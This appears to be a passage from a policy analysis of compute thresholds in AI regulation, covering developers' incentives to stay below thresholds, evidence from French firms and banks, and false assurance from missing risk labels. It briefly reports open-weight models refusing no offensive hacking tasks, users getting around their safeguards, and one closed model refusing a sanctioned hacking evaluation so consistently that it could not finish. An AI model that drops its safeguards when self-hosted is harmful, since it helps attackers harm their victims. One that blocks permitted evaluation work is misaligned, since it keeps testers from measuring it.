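Let c be the training compute of a planned model and V(c) the profit the developer expects from it. Once c reaches the threshold T, the developer also pays a cost K. It compares the size it would choose if there were no threshold with the largest size that stays under T. It stays below if

V(best size) − V(just under T) < K

or, in words, if the bigger model's extra profit is less than the cost of crossing.

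In an invented example, a developer would earn 100 from a model just under the threshold and 112 from the larger model it would prefer to build, which is over the threshold. If the legal duties cost 5, the larger model leaves 107, so the developer builds it. Now suppose some customers respond to the label by demanding broader indemnities, and others want a lower price because their insurance premiums have gone up. If this costs the developer another 10, the larger model leaves 112 − 5 − 10 = 97, so the developer builds the smaller one.

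The law is the same in both cases, but contracts and insurance raised K from 5 to 15, which changed the decision. A legislature that counts only the cost of compliance could therefore underestimate how many developers will stay below its threshold.

K should include only costs that reach the developer. If a software firm spends $50,000 renegotiating its contracts after a model gets a label, but keeps buying the model at the same price, the developer loses nothing. Those costs can influence the size of the developer's next model only if the firm switches models or negotiates a lower price.

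The private part of K is probably small for the official labels at the moment. Nobody has documented a provider changing its terms, or an insurer changing its prices, because of the EU's systemic-risk class. The clearest observed jump in terms is that customers lose zero data retention on Anthropic's Covered Models, but Anthropic imposed that itself and didn't publish a threshold. Customers can also go beyond what a label requires, as some did after the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, though that case was unusually political.

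### The firms that stop at 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must, among other duties, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, adopt a profit-sharing plan and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure how firms responded to the threshold. Their main results come from about 200,000 manufacturers.

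The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France, it bulges just below 50 employees, drops sharply at 50, and returns to a smooth decline at around 59, at a lower level than before. The United States has no such bulge. French firms are also more likely to stay the same size at 49 employees: 12 percent did so for two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. Firms just under the threshold are unusually productive for their size, which makes sense if some of them would otherwise have grown.

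The duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The jump at the 50th employee is quite small, around a fifth of one worker's annual pay, and the cost then rises with each extra worker. One kind of firm would profit equally from staying at 49 employees or growing to 59. Garicano and colleagues estimate that growing would bring such a firm about €13,900 a year in extra profit before the duties, which would cost it the same amount, so V(best size) − V(just under T) equals K. As a check, they compared the accounts of firms of the two sizes and found a similar difference of about €13,500.

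So K doesn't have to be large to produce visible avoidance, but the firms that hold back are those that would otherwise be only slightly over the threshold. An employer that wants 500 workers may hire somewhat fewer because of the extra cost, but it doesn't shrink to 49 to avoid that cost.

The French pattern is also unusually clear. Studies of Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India, which Garicano and colleagues cite, found slower firm growth just under a threshold but little bunching. Overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or errors in the employment data might explain the difference. AI has all three problems. The EU and the US states use different compute thresholds, and the EU adds its one-third rule for companies that modify a model. Enforcement has barely begun, and outsiders mostly have to estimate how much compute a developer used.

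### Banks and credit ratings

Once a US bank has more than $10 billion in assets, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 caps the fees it can collect when its customers pay by debit card, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises it directly. K is therefore partly lost revenue, and it depends on the bank's business. A bank with millions of debit cards has a strong reason to stop at $9.9 billion, while one that mostly lends to property developers has much less reason to. In the model, the least attractive size is just over the threshold. A bank near the threshold can also merge with another and end up far above it, where the extra profit covers the cost.

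The law creates the cliff in both of these examples, but private contracts can create one without a regulator requiring it, as they do with credit ratings. Some loan and derivatives contracts contain a rating trigger, which lets one party demand collateral or end the contract if an agency cuts the other party's credit rating below a stated grade. Lenders use the agency's grade because it's cheaper than investigating the borrower themselves, and a buyer might use somebody else's AI label for the same reason.

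The insurer AIG had sold protection on mortgage-linked securities, and the collateral it owed its customers depended partly on its own credit rating. On 15 September 2008 the three main rating agencies downgraded it. The downgrade allowed AIG's customers to demand billions of dollars more in collateral, even though it added no losses on the securities themselves. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the company up to $85 billion. AIG needed the loan only partly because of the downgrade, since the falling value of the securities had been producing collateral calls for months.

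If many contracts refer to the same label, one designation could likewise change all of them on the same day. The worst feature of rating triggers is that paying out collateral weakens a company and makes another downgrade more likely. AI labels don't have this feedback loop, because losing customers doesn't push a developer's model further over a compute threshold.

### The American thresholds

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the statute text published by Counsel Stack. The law also defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, has annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to the California Department of Technology.

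New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure. An early version of the bill, on the New York State Senate website, also required the compute to cost more than $100 million. But it would have covered a model of any size made by distillation, which transfers a large model's knowledge to another model, so a developer couldn't have escaped it by selling only a small copy of a large model.

The most detailed federal proposal, the bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two higher tiers, which depend on the company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the duties of each tier.

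| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
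| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Submit to ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

Even the bottom tier would expose a developer to more than reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. A business customer might well worry more about that power than about the reports, and ask for better terms because of it.

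None of this is law. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 and the House sent it to two committees, the last steps that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists. If it passed, it would override the parts of the California and New York laws that deal with the same subject. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by late September.

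### Do models stop just short of the line?

If developers behaved like French employers, models would pile up just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and be scarce just above. The best public data come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates training compute. It lists 33 publicly disclosed models, released or announced up to about the middle of 2025, that it thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of them:

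| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.6 to 1.8 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2.1 to 3.8 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 5.0 to 6.4 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 6.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |

Developers don't seem to be avoiding the thresholds. Six models exceed the EU threshold by no more than about a fifth, the range where the French data have a gap. One is Mistral Large, from a French company that could hardly ignore EU law. The closest model under the US threshold is GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, which is well below it.

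However, the list provides little evidence about models below 10^25, because Epoch AI was searching for models above it. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. Models could be clustered just below the threshold, either among those 22 or among models that nobody has examined.

The timing doesn't fit either, because most of these developers made their decisions before the EU duties began in August 2025 and before California passed SB 53. A Biden-era executive order, since revoked, did require developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but K was small when the only duty was to report.

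The compute estimates themselves are rough. When a developer doesn't disclose enough about a model, Epoch AI often works backwards from its test scores. It checked this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of them, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold. Such errors can hide a threshold's effect. Garicano and colleagues find that if employment records were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the effect of the French rules would be almost impossible to see in a graph, even with hundreds of thousands of firms.

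Even with perfect measurements, avoidance is hard to detect when few models are near a threshold. Suppose there are 20 such models, and chance alone would put about half of them on each side. If three developers each shrink a model to avoid the label, a 10–10 split becomes 13 below and 7 above. Twenty coin tosses give 13 or more heads about 13 percent of the time, so nobody could tell that split from luck. Avoidance will become easier to detect as more models approach the thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

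*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, but cautions that this may be too high if the rules make it less attractive to release models in the regulated class. It gives no example of this happening.

Even a clear cluster of models below a threshold would not by itself show that developers were avoiding it, because they have other reasons to use less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies invested heavily in more efficient training methods. The best evidence of avoidance would be an internal document showing that a developer reduced a planned training run after reading the Act, for example from 1.3 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators might obtain such a document, but nobody has published one.

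A developer might also change how it counts compute instead of changing the model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that technical ambiguities in the counting rules create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for closing them. It also warns against rules that discourage developers from reducing risks. For example, if compute used for safety training counts towards the threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to do less safety training.

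Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that capability can increase even when the training compute counted toward the thresholds does not. A developer that stays below a threshold may therefore give up less than the model assumes.

### Why a developer might cross anyway

The most obvious objection is that leading developers gain too much from scale to stay below a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a developer stopped just under 10^26 FLOP while a rival at the same level kept up that pace, it would have a fifth of the rival's compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one.

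This objection is convincing for the leaders, but not for the companies just behind them, whose best model might need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and whose customers would barely notice the difference at 9.9 × 10^24. The French evidence suggests watching these developers. Larger models also aren't always much better. Transformer notes that experts didn't judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, although xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model. If extra compute adds little profit, even a small K can be enough to keep a developer below the threshold.

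Others doubt that K is large enough to matter. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules about what a developer may do with its systems from rules about how it does its work, such as a duty to register a model. They write that for the second kind, the worst consequence of a badly placed threshold is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. This is a fair answer to people who oppose registration because of cliffs, but it covers only the legal part of K. In the invented example, the legal part was 5, which the developer was willing to accept until its customers added 10.

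Customers might instead treat the label as a recommendation, which would encourage developers to cross the threshold. If the label brings in extra sales worth 4 in the example, the bigger model leaves the developer with 97 + 4 = 101, and the developer crosses the threshold. No public data show which reaction is more common.

The threshold for the US covered frontier model label is secret, so a developer can't deliberately stay just below it. It can only guess that a more capable model is more likely to get the label. Suppose a smaller model is worth 100 without the label and a bigger one 112, and the label reduces either value by K. The developer puts the chance of getting the label at 20 percent for the smaller model and 60 percent for the bigger one. If K is 15, it expects 100 − 0.2 × 15 = 97 from the smaller model and 112 − 0.6 × 15 = 103 from the bigger one, so it goes ahead with the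 bigger one. If K is 40, it expects 92 and 88, so it chooses the smaller one.

Because the threshold is secret, developers should not bunch just below it, but they may be a little more cautious over a wide range, including some whose models would never have reached the threshold. That would be even harder to detect than bunching. The label also depends on hacking ability, so a developer could try to avoid it by making a large model worse at finding software flaws, which officials might welcome. The executive order allows a developer to ask the government whether a model in development is covered. A developer that asks learns roughly where the threshold is and may again have an incentive to stay just below it.

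### Ways to soften the cliff

Hardly anyone in this debate defends a single compute number as sufficient. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), participants generally agreed on having several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about the role of training compute and the number of thresholds. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to change both the numbers and the metrics. The AI company Cohere goes further in *The Limits of Thresholds*, suggesting that static thresholds could encourage developers to game the number instead of reducing risks, and recommends thresholds that change over time. Cohere develops models itself, so it has an interest in where governments set thresholds.

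Changing a threshold doesn't remove the cliff, but it can keep an outdated threshold from covering ordinary models. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, but they could only raise them, not lower them. If efficient training made a model dangerous at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, officials would need a new law to cover it. A developer that expected an increase might also postpone a large training run until the new threshold took effect, at least 180 days after publication. California's SB 53 is more open-ended. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, taking account of federal and international thresholds.

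Phasing in the duties has a limited effect on the incentive to stay below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer would have at least 90 days to publish its safety framework and hire an auditor. That gives it time to plan but barely changes K. In the invented example, even a much longer delay would not change the developer's choice. If the model sells for two years and the legal duties start only in the second, they cost 2.5 instead of 5. Customers still add 10, so the bigger model leaves 112 − 2.5 − 10 = 99.5, and the developer still builds the smaller one.

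Several tiers work better than a single threshold if contract terms also scale with the tiers. Suppose a legislature splits the duties so that the first tier costs only 3, and customers respond in proportion, adding another 3. The bigger model then leaves the developer with 112 − 3 − 3 = 106, so the developer crosses the threshold. But if customers apply their full terms to any labeled model, the bigger model leaves only 112 − 3 − 10 = 99, and the developer stays below the threshold despite the extra tiers. This can happen with credit ratings, where agencies use about twenty grades but a contract can still put a cliff at one of them.

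Banking law has examples of both moving a threshold and adding tiers. In 2018 Congress raised the level at which the strictest supervision becomes automatic from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve then divided large banks into four categories with different requirements. Requirements now increase less at each threshold than they did before, but there are more thresholds.

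Another option is to apply the threshold to the company instead of the model. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do this in part, since their heavier duties depend on revenue. A company has to turn away business to stay below a revenue threshold. For example, a developer that expects $600 million in revenue next year and earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar would give up $20 million in profit by staying at California's $500 million. It would do this only if the large-developer duties cost more than that, which they probably don't for most companies in that position.

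Labeling the company rather than each model also reduces the incentive to keep new models below the threshold. Under both texts, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10^26 FLOP. After that, keeping the next model just under the threshold may save the company some reporting but doesn't change its status. The incentive is therefore strongest for a company that has never trained a model above the threshold.

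Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. A lab that spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would stay out of the upper two tiers of the FRONTIER Act, because both require revenue as well as spending. If customers treat a company's status as the label, they may also apply stricter terms to everything it sells, including small models that nobody worries about.

The remaining remedy is to let officials designate models below the line, as the European Commission can, which makes staying below less rewarding. In the example, with K at 15, crossing the line leaves the developer with 97. Staying below leaves it with 100 if the model remains unlabelled, but designation would also cost it 15. If the chance of designation is p, the smaller model is worth 100 − 15p on average. Once p is above 20 percent, the developer does better to build the larger model it originally wanted.

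In practice p is probably close to zero, since there is no public example of the Commission designating a model on grounds other than compute. If the Commission began making such designations often enough to change developers' plans, customers would also be worse off, because they could no longer rely on the published number.

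## Whether unlabelled models get false assurance

A missing risk label is evidence of safety only if someone tested the model for the danger that worries the buyer, and often no one did. According to press reports, the US framework leaves out open-weight models. The best of these are, by recent estimates, only about four to eight months behind the best closed models.

### Four reasons for a missing label

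A model can lack a label because an assessor tested it and found that it fell below the threshold, because nobody tested it, or because the scheme excludes its type. Whatever the reason, the label may also concern a different danger from the one the buyer has in mind, so even a perfect test wouldn't help.

| Why the model has no label | What the buyer can infer | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, below the threshold | It probably lacks the tested ability | Which version did the assessor test, and when? |
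| Never tested | Nothing | Can anyone test it now? |
| The scheme leaves out its type | Nothing | Has anyone tested it outside the scheme? |
| The label concerns another danger | Nothing about the buyer's own risk | What evidence is there on that risk? |

The developer of a model below the EU's compute threshold has probably counted the compute, but perhaps nobody outside the company has checked what the model can do. For most buyers, such a model is closer to one that was never tested than to one that was tested and fell below the threshold.

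Suppose the firm that sells note-writing software to hospitals asks only "Is the model labelled?" in its supplier contracts. A supplier can truthfully answer "no" in all four situations. The firm would record the same answer for a model that government experts had tested for three weeks and for one that nobody outside the developer had ever run.

### How much the missing label is worth

In an invented example, assessors test 100 models, of which 10 are hazardous. They put the label on 8 of the hazardous models and, by mistake, on 5 harmless ones.

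| | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Unlabelled | 2 | 85 | 2.3% |
| All models | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A buyer who picks an unlabelled model at random has a 2 in 87 chance of getting a hazardous one, compared with 1 in 10 if there were no labels. So the missing label is evidence of safety, and it is reasonable to prefer unlabelled models. But buyers would be wrong to treat the remaining 2.3 percent risk as zero. If a hazardous model would cost the buyer $1 million, the expected cost of an unlabelled one is about $23,000, so a $10,000 test that reliably found the problem would be worth paying for.

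The figure of 2.3 percent also holds only if the assessors tested every model. If there are another 20 open-weight models that the scheme leaves out, and 10 percent of them, or 2, are hazardous, then 4 of the 107 unlabelled models are hazardous, or about 3.7 percent. But the risk is still 2.3 percent for the 87 that were tested, and for the other 20 it is 10 percent, as it would be without the scheme. A buyer who asks only about the label can't tell which group a model belongs to.

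### A hacking test and a wrong dose

The hospital firm worries mostly about wrong drug doses, but the NSA's tests measure hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the executive order focuses mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, continuing a shift away from the broader safety concerns of the Biden-era order.

Suppose 20 of the 100 tested models make dangerous dosing mistakes, and that this is unrelated to how well they hack. Then about 20 percent of the 87 unlabelled models make them too, and the firm learns nothing about dosing from the missing label. The missing label could even be misleading, because the labelled models are highly capable and may also be better at medicine. If only 1 of the 13 labelled models makes dangerous dosing mistakes, 19 of the 87 unlabelled ones do, or 21.8 percent, which is slightly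 worse than the 20 percent among all 100.

The firm can learn much more by testing the model itself on, say, 1,000 dictations with known correct doses. If the model gets every dose right, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate on similar dictations is below 0.3 percent, using the standard rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of tests.

### Where the open-weight exclusion comes from

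The exclusion comes from the framework that the White House showed to selected companies on 4 August, which is known only through unnamed people. It isn't in the published text of the executive order, which refers to "AI models" and doesn't mention open weights.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework can cover only closed-source models. A covered model must also be "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Axios also reported a statement in the framework that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett that the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

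The accounts differ on whose open models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) mentions only those made by US companies. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also described an exemption for American open-weight models, but added that the framework asks developers to submit only closed American models. If so, the narrower wording makes no practical difference, because Chinese open models would be outside the framework anyway. Nolan also reads them as excluded, and notes that this seems to exempt the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

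Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that exempt open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. Stan reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Publishing it would settle most of these questions.

It is also unclear whether the framework's definition binds the NSA director. The order contains no exception for open models, so the director could label one a covered frontier model without violating the order. That seems unlikely, though, if the administration's framework excludes them. A supplier that guarantees its open model "is not a covered frontier model" would be relying on press accounts of a definition it probably hasn't read.

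Some models outside the framework have still been tested. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has published results for several Chinese open models. So buyers can find out more about the hacking ability of some excluded models than about the NSA's findings on any closed model.

### How soon a labelled ability appears without a label

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives open and closed models the same hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.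 AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer of these simulations.

A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from 16 October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The gap in overall ability is less certain. Epoch AI calculated an average of four months for the first part of 2026, while Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The measured gap also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

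Suppose the NSA director labels a closed model that goes on sale on 1 January 2027. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between 1 May and 1 August. Under the reported framework, it would have no label. A bank whose contracts prohibit labelled models would have to refuse the closed model but could accept the open one.

The lag could be longer. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's July model, performed "significantly below" the latest closed models.

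But open models can already do serious damage. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model, has now solved some too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

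An open model can be more dangerous than a closed one of equal ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks it was given by the campaign group SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. According to CAISI, people who run an open model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist ordinary attempts to trick the model.

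These dangers mainly affect the victims of attackers and hardly affect a hospital that uses the model to write notes. An open model might reduce some risks for the hospital firm. The firm could run it privately, which would avoid Anthropic's 30-day storage, and no developer or government could switch off its copy remotely, as happened to Fable 5. These are good reasons to choose an open model, but the lack of a label is not.

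### Changes after the test, and models that work together

An assessment describes a model as it was when tested. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios. That makes the government more likely to test the version customers get at launch, but it doesn't address changes the developer makes later through further training.

A customer can make such changes too. Suppose the hospital firm fine-tunes an unlabelled model on 50,000 old notes, and the model starts leaving out the units after a dose, as some of the doctors did. The supplier's statement that its model has no label is still true, but the firm is now using a different model, which nobody has assessed.

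Many products also combine several models. Suppose the firm's software uses three of the 87 unlabelled models from the earlier example, one to transcribe the dictation, one to write the note and one to check the doses. The chance that at least one is hazardous is 1 − (85/87 × 84/86 × 83/85), or about 6.8 percent, roughly three times the chance for a single model.

That calculation counts only faults within individual models. The transcription model might occasionally write "milligrams" when the doctor said "micrograms". A doctor who reads the draft will probably notice the error. But if the system can send prescriptions straight to a pharmacy, and the checking model sees only the transcript, the patient could get a thousand times the intended dose.

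De Mooy would extend assessments to the whole system, including which models call which others and what tools and data they can access. She would also make whoever assembles the system accountable for it. Here that is the hospital firm, the only company that knows how the parts fit together. It is sensible to give the firm this duty, but the duty is a heavy one for a small business.

### What people infer from a missing warning

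Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in people reading the news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether warnings on some false headlines make people more inclined to believe false ones without warnings. The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that had them, but people who saw warnings rated the headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate than a control group did.

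In the second, 1,568 people chose which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they chose about 30 percent of the false ones. When some false headlines had a "FALSE" stamp, the share people chose fell to about 16 percent for those headlines but rose to about 36 percent for false headlines without a stamp.

Another group also saw "TRUE" stamps on some of the true headlines. In that group the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, presumably because an unstamped headline now looked as if nobody had checked it.

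Pennycook and colleagues also show mathematically that a rational reader could make this inference. If fact-checkers check many headlines, a missing warning is some evidence that a story is true, just as a missing label was some evidence about the 87 tested models. Readers go wrong when they overestimate how many headlines the fact-checkers have checked.

The effect doesn't always appear. In a similar experiment, *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that warnings on some headlines didn't change how accurate people thought the others were. The effect is therefore probably small and sensitive to how the warnings look and how many there are.

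Neither experiment involved people buying AI. A purchasing officer has weeks rather than seconds to decide, can question the supplier and may have to answer for a bad choice, all of which should make the mistake less likely. But most people have some idea whether a political headline is plausible, while few buyers can judge a frontier model. An officer may also care more about having a clear answer on file than about what the answer means. Professionals do rely on other people's labels, as lenders do with credit ratings.

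TechTarget predicts that the executive order will affect trust in suppliers and purchases of frontier models. Researchers could test for false assurance directly and fairly cheaply by giving 200 purchasing officers the same supplier file, except that half would read that the model "is not on the list" and half that "nobody has assessed this model". If the first group asked for fewer tests, that would be good evidence of false assurance.

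### When a label or a review looks like approval

Some buyers may make the opposite mistake and treat government attention as a recommendation. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs fear customers will prefer closed models they see as "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model, so they may not be able to gain this advantage.

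De Mooy notes that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say their models successfully completed the review. But the government hasn't published a pass mark, so a company could truthfully announce a completed review of a model whose hacking ability had alarmed the testers. In the invented example, a buyer who took the label itself as approval would be choosing from 13 models, 8 of them hazardous.

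A reviewed model may still be safer than an equally capable one that nobody examined, if the testers found a weakness and the developer fixed it before launch. But buyers can only take the fix into account if they know about it, and nothing in the order requires the government or the developer to tell them.

Customers could misread a missing label in two ways, and both could hurt developers of open models. One customer might take it as proof that a model is safe and skip the tests that would have found its faults. Another might assume the model wasn't good enough for the government to label, and buy a closed one instead.

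### "Not assessed", a stated scope and an expiry date

The most direct remedy is a third status, "not assessed". In the example with 20 extra models, buyers would see 13 labelled models, 87 that assessors had found below the threshold, and 20 that nobody had assessed. They could then ask for more evidence about the 20, whose risk is more than four times that of the 87. The headline experiments offer some indirect support, because the "TRUE" stamps made it clearer what a missing stamp meant. A "not checked" stamp would have been a closer comparison, but the experiments didn't include one.

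The third status would have drawbacks. It would hurt small developers that the government never invited, even if their models were harmless. If almost every model on the market had it, buyers would soon stop noticing it. It would also make "tested, below the threshold" a separate status, which suppliers would advertise as a safety certificate.

A stated scope would make that harder. The status would name the danger, the version and the conditions of the test, for example "tested for hacking ability, version 2.1, safeguards on". AISI does something similar in its report on open models, warning that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its hacking results. The US government could publish the scope of a test without revealing the questions or the threshold. But it would have to reveal which models it had tested, which it hasn't done so far.

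To deal with outdated assessments, a model's status could expire after a fixed period or as soon as the developer changes the model. An assessment can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people find better ways to use it. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune its methods to them.

Retesting would need far more capacity than the government has shown. If each status lasted six months, assessors would have to run 174 tests a year just to keep the 87 unlabelled models up to date. According to Tillipman, CAISI had completed a little over 40 assessments in total before the executive order. A longer period for models that haven't changed would be more realistic. Contracts would also need a grace period of perhaps 60 days, so that a supplier wouldn't break a promise to use only assessed models because the assessor was running late.

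Buyers can adopt much of this without waiting for a government. The hospital firm could ask who assessed this version of a model, for what danger and when, and whether anyone has changed it since, instead of asking whether the model is labelled. It could accept "not assessed" as an honest answer. It will probably get that answer on drug doses, and would then have to run its own 1,000 dictations.
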